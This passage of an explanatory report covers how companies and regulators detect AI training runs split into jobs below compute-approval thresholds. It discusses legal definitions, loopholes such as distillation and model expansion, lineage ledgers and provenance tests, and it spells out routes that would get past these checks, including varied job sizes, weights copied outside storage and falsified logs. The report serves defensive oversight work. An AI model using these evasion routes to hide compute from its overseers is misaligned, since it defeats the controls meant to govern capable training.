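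Carril's results for the United States point the other way. Contracts under the stricter rules did worse after signing, judged by delays, cost overruns and later changes. These measures show how smoothly a contract ran, not whether the purchase was worthwhile, although better results on them went with better service in a sample of IT contracts. Carril also estimated that complying with the stricter rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract, about 13% of the value of a contract at the old $100,000 limit.

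Evidence from Colombia and Italy also gives some support for leniency. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from manipulation at the lower limit, and the final price was lower. The Italian study described on VoxEU, an economics website, found that manipulation reduced the number of bidders but also reduced delays and cost overruns. Italy has some of the strictest purchasing rules in the world, which may be why avoiding them helped.

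Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences between the officials studied. In Carril's model, some officials try to get the government a good deal, and others overpay through corruption or inefficiency. Strict rules stop the second group from wasting money but impose paperwork on both. Carril estimated that the first group handled over 82% of transactions and that the best limit would be $345,000. The government has since set the limit at $350,000 by adjusting for inflation. In a country with more officials who overpay, the best limit under the same model would be lower, which fits the Hungarian results.

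Carril's side of the argument offers an AI company only limited reassurance, because these studies measure average results over thousands of contracts, and a few bad ones hardly affect the average. A compute limit exists largely because of rare cases. If 99 of 100 split runs were harmless and the last produced a dangerous model that nobody had tested, the average would still look excellent. The studies are more useful for assessing the burden of approval, which falls on everybody and is easy for companies to overlook.

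### The test applied to job sizes

Suppose the company in the invented example sorts its jobs by size into bins 2,000 GPU-hours wide. In a three-week period, it would normally expect 10 jobs between 48,000 GPU-hours and the 50,000 limit. The split run adds 21, bringing the count to 31. Chance would typically move the count by about three, so the excess stands out clearly. If the company normally had 100 such jobs, chance would typically move the count by about 10, and the same 21 jobs would be easy to miss.

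Splitting a very large run into jobs just under the limit would create an excess of jobs there but almost no gap just above the limit, because the only job missing would be the very large one. Researchers who trim a 52,000 GPU-hour experiment to 49,000 leave a gap at 52,000, close to the limit. An excess without a matching gap therefore deserves a closer look.

The spike could also be innocent, because people ask for round numbers of chips and whole days, and 2,000 chips for one day (48,000 chip-hours) falls just under the limit. The company can check whether the spike existed before the limit did. It can also change the limit for some teams, as the Colombian budget rules do for agencies. If the limit for those teams dropped to 40,000 chip-hours, one-day jobs that really need 2,000 chips would stay at 48,000 and go to an approver, while jobs sized to avoid approval would move below 40,000.

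Running the test separately for each team can show where the avoidance is concentrated. In Italian purchasing data, the Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) found that one large state-owned company seemed to manipulate contract values much more than local administrations and smaller central buyers did. A company that finds one team standing out in this way could start by asking that team why it sizes its jobs as it does. However, each team has far fewer large jobs than the whole cluster, so its results will be noisier.

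The company can also use the test to judge its own approval process. If approval time drops from a week to a day and the spike shrinks, most of the people submitting those jobs were probably avoiding the wait. If the spike stays the same, the wait was probably not the reason, and the company should look at what those jobs have in common. A wide gap above the limit with little excess below it suggests that researchers are giving up on medium-sized experiments, which would not show up in any approval log.

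The test is much weaker against a careful insider, because it depends on jobs clustering just below the limit. It would miss a run divided into jobs of varied sizes or jobs far smaller than the limit. A smooth distribution of job sizes is therefore decent evidence that ordinary staff aren't avoiding the approval form, but it does very little to rule out a deliberately hidden run.

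## Legal thresholds on training compute and the rules against dividing a run

Banks and purchasing officers have to work out which small items belong together. AI laws instead set a threshold on all the arithmetic used to train a model, so a developer gains nothing by dividing the run into daily jobs. A developer may still be able to move some of the work outside the legal definition of training compute, so the definition matters at least as much as the size of the threshold.

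### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model belongs in this group when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. According to an explanatory recital, this total includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data; fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data; and generating synthetic training data.

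The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do the sum. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer can estimate compute from hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average fraction of that speed the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates C for each period and adds up the results.

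In the invented example, H × U is 4 × 10^14, so each daily job uses about 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP and the 21 jobs together use 1.45 × 10^24. The Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The whole run uses more than 14 times that amount, but each job is below the threshold, so the model could escape the rules for general-purpose models altogether if the law counted jobs separately.

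The run is still far short of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 145 such jobs. The company's whole cluster could do that much computation in about three days. An internal limit therefore has to be much lower than the legal threshold to catch runs before they reach it.

The EU count has no time limit, unlike a bank's, which restarts from zero each business day. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through everything its provider later does to it, before or after release. If a provider goes back to a checkpoint after a year and trains it further, the new compute adds to the old.

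Providers should estimate total training compute before pre-training begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. If the estimate falls below the threshold, they should keep tracking actual use in case it grows. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used slightly more than 10^25.

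The guidelines also cover training split into separate pieces of work. If a developer trains several sets of weights and merges them, the compute used to train all of them counts. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, and neither does exploratory research that helps only through what people learned from it. The research exemption is sensible, but it depends on developers describing their own experiments honestly.

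The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the regulation aims to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with existing rules, which doesn't suggest a change to the compute threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required reports on any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

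The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates typically covered only the final pre-training run. If only that run counted, a developer could have stopped pre-training just below the threshold and done the rest of the work as fine-tuning.

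California's first attempt, SB 1047, partly shared this weakness because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law also covers developers who have started training and intend to reach that amount, so a developer can't claim exemption because its first job was small.

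New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models produced by distillation as well, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of an existing one. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law.

### When a second company continues the training

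The EU rules are looser when a company other than the original provider does the extra training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission reasons that smaller changes rarely alter a model's abilities or risks enough to justify new duties. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

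The test avoids burdening thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to public models. But it compares each modification with the original model separately, so several companies could each make a change below the threshold without any of them becoming responsible for the total.

An employer shouldn't copy this rule for its own teams. A third of the example run is 336,000 GPU-hours, or seven full daily jobs, so a second team could train the finished model for another week without anyone having to approve the result.

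### Four loopholes in a cumulative total

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques a developer could use to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which settled some of the questions for the EU.

| Technique | Fix that Pistillo and Villalobos propose | Position under the EU guidelines |
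|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one go or in total | The provider's own fine-tuning counts; another company's is subject to the one-third test |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Regulate the new model if the teacher is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Generating private training data counts; training the teacher doesn't |
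| Expanding a smaller model | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | The compute behind the reused weights counts |
| Extra computing when people use the model | Convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute and add that to the total | Doesn't count |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its training compute. Under this law, error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Error varies by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos count a 2% fall as a real improvement. That requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

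Pistillo and Villalobos want a minimum because fine-tuning is extremely common and typically uses less than 1% of a model's original compute. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of one family of models, Meta's Llama. No regulator could follow them all. But a company's scheduler already records every job, so counting small amounts of fine-tuning takes the company almost no extra work. The minimum also misses some important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

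Reusing a model saves compute because the new model, or student, doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two similar methods from reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a student needed about a tenth as many steps to perform as well as a system trained from scratch.

Their proposal to lower the threshold tenfold seems too blunt. It relies partly on cases where the student was about a tenth of the teacher's size, which doesn't guarantee that the student was as capable as the teacher. Another comparison in the same paper found a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Their other proposal, to regulate the student whenever the teacher is over the threshold, doesn't require estimating the saving, and it applies even if the developer never releases the teacher. The Commission instead left the teacher's training out of the student's total.

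Model expansion means building a trained small model into a larger one, which is then trained further. In published experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. If each stage is below the threshold but the two together exceed it, this is ordinary run splitting, and adding up their compute solves the problem. If the total is also below the threshold, the resulting model may still be as capable as one trained from scratch above it. The lower thresholds in the table are meant for that case.

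The fourth technique has the model do far more computing for each request, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best, while the training total stays the same. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. They admit that this would make the model expensive to run for many users, which should limit the technique's appeal. The cost would matter much less to an insider who wanted a capable model for a small group.

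Adjusting the threshold for each technique quickly gets complicated. At 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP, the example run would be over the proposed EU threshold if it used distillation and under it if it used model expansion. An internal rule with a low limit can avoid much of this complication.

### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more compute than the Commission does. Their first principle is to include all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, even for versions it abandons. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training a more powerful model used as its teacher.

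Casper and his co-authors criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. A narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work into categories that don't count, but a broad one is harder to apply because a company's research often benefits several models at once. Casper and his co-authors accept that some cases will remain unclear.

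They would exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, since it's often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. Without further conditions, a developer could publish a half-trained model and then resume training it as if it were someone else's. They therefore suggest counting the compute used to make anything the same developer released openly in, say, the six months before the project began. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't each do part of a model's training and report only their own share.

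The paper also calls for developers to submit itemised reports that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. A separate cost threshold would catch some of what a compute threshold misses. A company that buys services from an outside provider may not know how much compute they used, but it will have an invoice. A cost threshold would also help inside a company, where the finance department can see rented computing that never appears in the cluster's records.

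### Runs spread over several providers

Counting a project's total compute works only if somebody can see all of it. Many developers rent their computing, and a provider normally knows only how its customers use its own machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers help governments enforce AI rules. They warned that a customer might spread a training run over several providers or data centres, and compared this with structuring in banking.

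They suggest that providers measure how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total. Suppose a regulator is interested in runs of 10^25 FLOP and expects them to take 90 days. Such a run needs about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3,200 of the chips in the invented example. If a customer used that many chips for 30 days at each of three providers, each provider would see only a third of the total, but at a rate high enough to reach the threshold in 90 days. Some customers need that many chips for other work, so a high rate is a reason to ask questions but not evidence of splitting.

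Heim and colleagues also want providers to identify large customers reliably and to share limited information with one another without exposing trade secrets. They argue that this is manageable because few providers can supply enough chips for the largest runs.

They also think that a well-chosen threshold would discourage splitting. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to keep each share below it. This is a good argument about very large runs, but a run only slightly over the threshold could be split between just two providers. The EU threshold is also no longer just above the largest models. Around 20 models appeared to exceed it at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

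Heim and his co-authors think it is relatively easy to detect a run spread across one provider's data centres, because the provider has all the records. An AI company that owns its clusters also has these records, so it can detect runs divided by its own staff just as easily. Its reports to the government are less reliable, because the company would be checking itself and would have a reason to underreport. For such cases, they suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

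### Finding hardware that nobody has registered

A developer might also try to hide the hardware itself. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed existing legal thresholds using scattered, unregistered hardware, though at greater cost than in a single data centre. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt risky development of superhuman AI. The paper's countermeasures are designed mainly for such an agreement and go well beyond current law.

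| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

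These ratings are Rahman's judgements rather than the results of tests. The paper recommends the first four measures and rejects the other two.

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Scattered training is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and large numbers of missing chips are harder to explain. A server at a known location could also verify roughly where future chips are by timing their replies to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Existing chips lack this feature, and owners can't add it to many of them, so unregistered older hardware would remain a gap for years.

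MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the institute's proposed rule on registering clusters. The original rule covered any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, as well as smaller sets of chips networked to work together, so it already banned training spread across small sites. The post concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", because an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

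The revised rule also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model that a site can hold, so chips with a lot of memory for their speed were attractive to anyone trying to stay under a limit on speed alone. MIRI expects that the change will force an evader to use about five times as many sites and will nearly double the evader's costs. Rahman, in a paper published a month later, estimates the extra cost at about 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

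Every additional site makes the other countermeasures more effective. Each site needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the operation. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Investigators could also trace payments for hardware, because private buyers would struggle to hide purchases worth millions or billions of dollars. Inspecting even one site might produce evidence that leads to the rest.

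A lone insider using an employer's cluster wouldn't face most of these risks, because they don't need to buy chips or hire technicians. But the employer has the equivalent of a complete chip registry, since it knows where its chips are and which job each one is running.

No developer is publicly known to have split a run to avoid a legal threshold. Heim and his co-authors and Rahman discuss this as a possibility, and Rahman thinks the extra cost currently makes it unattractive. The laws are new and developers count their own compute, so the absence of known cases isn't strong evidence that nobody has tried.

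### What an internal rule can borrow

A company can apply the EU's basic idea to its own approval limit by counting every job that trains a model towards that model's total, however far apart the jobs run. In the invented example, the second daily job would bring the total to 96,000 GPU-hours, over the limit of 50,000. The scheduler could hold that job for approval before it started, so the other 19 would not run unnoticed.

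The rule should also state which derived models inherit a compute count. A fine-tuned copy or an expanded model should start from its parent's total. A merged model should start from the sum of its parents' totals, with any shared ancestor counted once. For distillation, the simplest rule would be to require approval for the student whenever the teacher needed it, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose for the law. Adding the teacher's whole total to every student's would exaggerate how much most students gain.

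With inherited counts, even a tiny experiment on a large model would begin above the limit. As with recurring purchases, the company can approve a model once, up to a stated total. A ten-GPU-hour experiment on an approved model would then go ahead without delay, but the same experiment on an unapproved model would need a signature, so the company might notice a hidden run even after the main training is over.

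The company has to get a run's total compute from the cluster's own records. It can't rely on self-reporting, as the law does with developers, because an insider hiding a run won't report an honest total.

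## Adding up the jobs that belong to one training run

To add up related jobs, a company has to decide how far back to count and which jobs to count together. Choosing the period is mostly arithmetic, but grouping the jobs is harder. If the company groups them badly, it can miss a split run completely or wrongly flag much of the research staff.

### How far back to count

Take a group of jobs and a look-back window of length W. At any time t, the sum is:

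S(t) = all the GPU-hours that jobs in the group used between t − W and t

The alarm goes off when S(t) ≥ T, where T is the approval threshold. Each new job request includes the number of chips and the run time, so the scheduler can calculate whether S will reach T while the job runs and, if so, hold the job before it starts.

In the invented example, T is 50,000 GPU-hours and the jobs use 48,000 a day. A one-day window has the same defect as the banks' daily total, because the sum never exceeds 48,000 and all 21 jobs go through. With a seven-day window, the sum reaches 50,000 one hour into the second day.

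With any window, though, a group that steadily uses slightly less than T/W can continue indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

| Window | Alarm in the example | Steady use that never triggers it | Time to finish the run at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Never | Just under 50,000 GPU-hours a day | 21 days |
| 7 days | Day 2 | Just under 7,143 a day (297 chips) | About 20 weeks |
| 30 days | Day 2 | Just under 1,667 a day (69 chips) | About 20 months |
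| 90 days | Day 2 | Just under 556 a day (23 chips) | About 5 years |

The slow version of the run takes about 20 windows however long the window is, because its total is about 20 times the limit. Working in bursts doesn't help, because after using nearly 50,000 GPU-hours in one day the group has to wait for that day to drop out of the window. Lengthening the window therefore delays an evader as much as lowering the threshold by the same factor would, without sending any more one-off jobs to an approver.

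The window should roll forward continuously. If the company uses calendar weeks, the total resets at a time everyone knows, and a job on Sunday and another on Monday are never added together.

Longer windows flag more people who are doing nothing unusual. In seven days the example cluster can supply 16.8 million GPU-hours, or 336 times the limit. If 300 researchers shared it equally, each would use 56,000 GPU-hours a week, and all of them would be flagged. With a 30-day window, the average would stay below the limit only if more than 1,440 people shared the cluster.

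The company could set a higher threshold for sums than for single jobs. A seven-day threshold of 200,000 would still catch the example on day five, but it would also quadruple the rate at which someone could use compute indefinitely without reaching it. The company would do better to group jobs so that a training run is counted separately from the dozens of unrelated experiments the same person is running.

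### Which jobs to group

| Jobs grouped by | What the sum catches | What it misses | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One person splitting a run under their own name | Several users acting together | A busy researcher |
| Project | A team that labels its work honestly | Jobs with a false project label | A big project that trains many separate models |
| Code | Jobs that run the same program | A run whose code changes along the way | Everyone who uses the standard training program |
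| Data | Jobs that read the same dataset | A run that reads different files each day | Everyone who trains on the company's main dataset |
| Checkpoint lineage | Jobs that continue from a recorded checkpoint | A new model trained on an old one's outputs | Small experiments on a large model |

Grouping by user is the easiest to set up, because the scheduler already knows who submitted each job. It fails when people share out the submissions. If seven colleagues took turns submitting the daily jobs, no one's seven-day sum would exceed 48,000.

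Automated systems often submit jobs for many people through one shared account. The account's total is always over the limit, so reviewers learn to ignore it and wouldn't notice one more job a day from a split-up training run. The company has to make these systems pass on the name of the person or AI agent behind each job.

Shared code or data is a poor basis for adding up compute across jobs, but it is a useful clue that jobs belong to the same training run. Matching code alone proves little, because most jobs on the cluster may share a training program. Two jobs from different users are much more likely to belong together if they read the same obscure dataset and the second starts where the first left off.

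A company can also group jobs by the kind of model they involve. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after it moved its Astra model to more secure facilities because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis. The overall total barely changed, so it would not have revealed the shift. But classes this broad are too coarse to find a run that takes up 2% of a cluster.

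### Following the checkpoints

Checkpoint lineage is the best basis for a sum, because it links the 21 jobs whoever submits them and whatever they call them.

The company can picture the record as a diagram. An arrow runs from each job to every checkpoint it saves, and from each checkpoint to every job that loads it. The ancestors of a model m are all the jobs from which a path of arrows leads to m. If g is the number of GPU-hours a job used, then:

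C(m) = the sum of g over all the ancestors of m, counting each job once

As in the EU's count, compute never drops out of this sum, so any steady rate of use eventually passes the threshold. Someone who used just under 7,143 GPU-hours a day would never trigger the seven-day alarm, but their model's lineage total would pass 50,000 GPU-hours on the eighth day.

A model's total should include only its ancestors, not every job connected to it. Suppose five researchers each spend 1,000 GPU-hours adapting the finished model. Each of the five resulting models took 1,009,000 GPU-hours, but adding up all the connected jobs would give 1,013,000. The difference is small here, but in a company where nearly everyone starts from the same base model, counting all connected jobs would put most of the company's research into one group.

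Counting only ancestors leaves out abandoned work. If a team discovers on day 15 that training has gone wrong and goes back to the checkpoint from day 12, the final model's total omits the three discarded days, which used 144,000 GPU-hours. This rarely matters for an approval rule, because a run that discards that much work has normally passed the limit already. A company that wants to know how much compute a model took in all can keep a second total that includes the discarded branches, as Casper and his co-authors recommend.

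The arrows should come from the storage system, which can log the files each job opens or writes. The training program could report the same thing, but the submitter may have written it. Storage logs are reliable only if jobs can't load weights from anywhere else. If an insider can keep a copy outside the system and bring it back under another name, the next job will look like the start of a new model with a total of zero.

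The company can check whether a model is really new by looking at its error at the start of training. A language model with random weights does no better than guessing, so its error starts high and falls steeply in the first hours. If a supposedly new model starts with a low error, it probably began with weights that were already trained. An insider could falsify the error log too, so the company would do best to measure the error directly from a saved checkpoint.

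Even a complete record of checkpoints doesn't capture distillation, one of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. The student model never loads the teacher model's weights, so no arrow connects them. To link them, the company has to record which model generated each dataset, then add arrows from that model to the dataset and from the dataset to every job that trains on it.

OpenAI wants something similar for safety reasons. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site ITHome, the company's September 2026 guidelines call for training processes that make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading another model's answers, so that staff can undo the effects. A company that kept such a record could also use it to find student models secretly trained on another model's outputs.

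### Testing the weights for a common ancestor

If the record is incomplete, an investigator can check the models themselves for evidence that one was built from another. Several research groups have developed tests for this, mostly to detect copying of published models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses a standard statistical test to check whether two models were trained independently. The test measures how similar their weights are, then repeats the measurement on many altered copies that would be just as likely as the originals if the models were trained independently. One way to make such copies is to reorder a model's internal units, because training from a random start doesn't favour any particular order. If the real pair is more similar than all of 99 copies, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 100. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model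 from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also compares weights, and it tests whether the comparison detects distilled models. Training gives many networks of the same type a similar structure even when they have no common ancestor, so the method removes this shared structure and compares what is left. On small test networks and versions of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, the resulting score perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned copies, copies with some weights removed and copies stored at lower precision. In a separate trial on ten public versions of Llama 2, the score correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

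The test scored distilled models as unrelated to their teachers. That is the right result for studying ancestry through weights, but it means the test can't replace a record of which model generated the training data.

A third method needs only a model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspected parent and child and measures how often their answers match. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares this match rate with the rates for a set of control models. It works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. The test was designed for models that inherit their parent's weights, but it might also detect distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers.

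These tests could connect the example run's checkpoints to one another, but not to an existing model, because the insider trained it from scratch. An auditor who found 21 unregistered files of the same shape under seven people's names could compare all 210 pairs, discover that the files belong to one family and add up the jobs that made them. The score from Thakur and Khoury is the same in both directions, so the auditor would need file dates or job logs to put the checkpoints in order.

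These tests can be run only after the computing is done, and only if the files still exist, so they are better for checking the lineage record than for replacing it. A company could run one on any large unregistered file it finds in storage.

### A procedure for cloud providers

The problem is harder for cloud providers, because they normally can't look at their customers' code, data or weights. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a procedure that uses only measurements taken from outside. The paper builds on proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist also worked on.

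For each job, the provider records the customer's identity and declared purpose, the total number of arithmetic operations, the duration and the network traffic. It compares these with four thresholds.

| Threshold | What it limits | How Seferis and Fist would set it |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations | The legal threshold, such as 10^26, for sums; about a hundredth of that for single jobs |
| R | Operations per second | Low enough that a leading model would take at least three or four years to train |
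| B | Data per second between machines within a job | Near the speed of the best connections between chips |
| D | Data exchanged between separate jobs | The size of a leading model times the expected number of training updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

The procedure sorts the jobs and then adds them up:

1. If the customer declares that a job is training, label it "training".
2. Otherwise, compare the job with C, R and B. If it reaches all three, label it "training". If it reaches one or two, label it "potentially training". If it reaches none, label it "non-training" and ignore it from then on.
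3. Take every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of the last, and collect the jobs in it that could be training.
4. Add up jobs that ran one after another. If their total reaches C or their combined speed reaches R, mark the customer for inspection.
5. Do the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more data than D.
6. Finally, add both kinds together and repeat the test.

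Seferis and Fist would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one, so the three labels err on the side of suspicion. They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it and can't remove the arithmetic that training requires.

At the invented company's scale, C would be 50,000 GPU-hours for combined jobs and 500 for single jobs. Each daily job is far above 500 GPU-hours, so it would count as at least "potentially training", and the second job would bring the total above 50,000.

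### How well the procedure holds up

Seferis and Fist argue for their procedure but didn't test it on real or simulated job records, so nobody knows how many split runs it would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent the training of leading models. Their conclusion that detection is "probably" feasible seems fair, but they also call it practical, which is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate.

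The published algorithm also takes as input only jobs that are running or waiting to run, which is probably an oversight. Someone who submitted each of the 21 jobs after the previous one had finished would never have two of them in the input at once. The input should include finished jobs too.

The paper's argument about jobs that run in sequence is otherwise strong. A chain of jobs can't run faster on average than its fastest job. If every job stays below R, the whole chain will take years, so it does little harm to ignore jobs that fall below all the thresholds in step 2.

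These steps can miss a training run split into jobs that run at the same time. Many slow jobs can be fast in combination, but step 2 discards any that fall below C, R and B before step 5 checks whether they are exchanging data. The solution is to measure the exchanges before discarding any jobs, which is easy for a company with a complete record of its own network.

Step 5 should work against ordinary parallel training, in which the jobs have to exchange data constantly. Suppose a model takes up 200 gigabytes and is updated 100,000 times. If two jobs exchanged a full copy of the model after each update, they would send about 20 million gigabytes. Setting D a thousand times lower puts the threshold at 20,000 gigabytes. Researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication than usual, but in this example that would still be 40,000 gigabytes, twice the threshold. Those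 experiments used only four servers with eight chips each, and it isn't clear that the technique works as well for leading models.

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently. For example, a developer could train several specialist models separately and combine them at the end. A company can deal with this better than a cloud provider can. The job that combines the specialists has to load all of their weights, so its lineage total includes all the compute used to train them, and the scheduler can hold the job for approval. By then most of the computing is done, but the combined model doesn't exist yet.

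A company should probably leave out the speed threshold. To make a run of 10^26 operations last three years, R would have to equal the output of about 2,600 of the example's chips, and few customers rent that many. But R would have to equal the output of only about 38 chips to make the example run last that long, and two chips for a run of 50,000 GPU-hours. Nearly every job on a research cluster is faster than that and would set off the alarm, making it useless.

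The procedure also examines one customer at a time, which amounts to grouping by user. It can link several accounts if the provider knows they belong to the same customer, but it cannot connect seven customers who are working together.

Seferis and Fist list five assumptions about cloud providers and their customers, and a single company with its own cluster satisfies most of them more easily:

- **Few providers.** The paper assumes there are fewer than ten that can support the largest runs. Inside a company there is one.
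- **Measurements.** Providers already collect most of what the procedure needs, but they don't collect code or data. Chips that could confirm what they are running without revealing it would take an estimated two to four years to introduce. An employer can simply read the files.
- **Identity.** Providers have to verify who their customers are. A company knows its staff.
- **Sharing.** Providers would have to exchange information with each other or a regulator, perhaps across rival countries. A company only has to combine its own records with those of any cluster it rents.
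- **Time.** The paper assumes that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and it treats a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe" because the model would be out of date.

An insider may well be in a hurry too, but the company can't assume so. If the company considers a three-year delay safe, its window needs to be about 55 days long, because the slow version of the run takes 20 windows.

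Even then, a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods each year cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, the example run would need about 37,000 GPU-hours after three years and would fit into a single job below the approval limit. Seferis and Fist therefore recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly.

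### A ledger of every job

To add up jobs by lineage, a company needs a ledger that links each job to the others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such a ledger might contain. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down, and they designed the ledger so that outsiders could verify how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable.

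Every entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. An entry for a research job also lists its code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one. An entry for a company's internal use of a model lists any AI research jobs the model launched and whether its outputs feed into training.

With these pointers, the company could trace any job back to whoever set it off. If an AI agent launched all 21 jobs in the example, or started other agents that did, the jobs would all trace back to the same source and the company could add them up. The note about outputs would also help expose distillation, if people fill it in honestly.

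But the pointers show who started a job, not which weights it loaded. If seven people launched the jobs by hand, the trails would end at seven different names. The ledger requires the model's name for jobs that run or monitor a model, but not for research jobs. A company that wanted to catch split runs would have to add to the ledger the checkpoints that each job loads and saves.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even with those incentives. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

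An error of 6% may be acceptable in a public report on a company's priorities, but if it means 6% of all the company's computing, it is far too large for finding a hidden run. On the example cluster, that would be 144,000 GPU-hours a day, three times what the split run uses.

They name several risks that would remain. Executives might lie. A company could also make its figures look better without lying outright, mainly by using computing from outside the company or by classifying research on more capable models as something else. And people inside the company could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, which is the risk an approval limit is meant to address.

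### Checking that the ledger is complete

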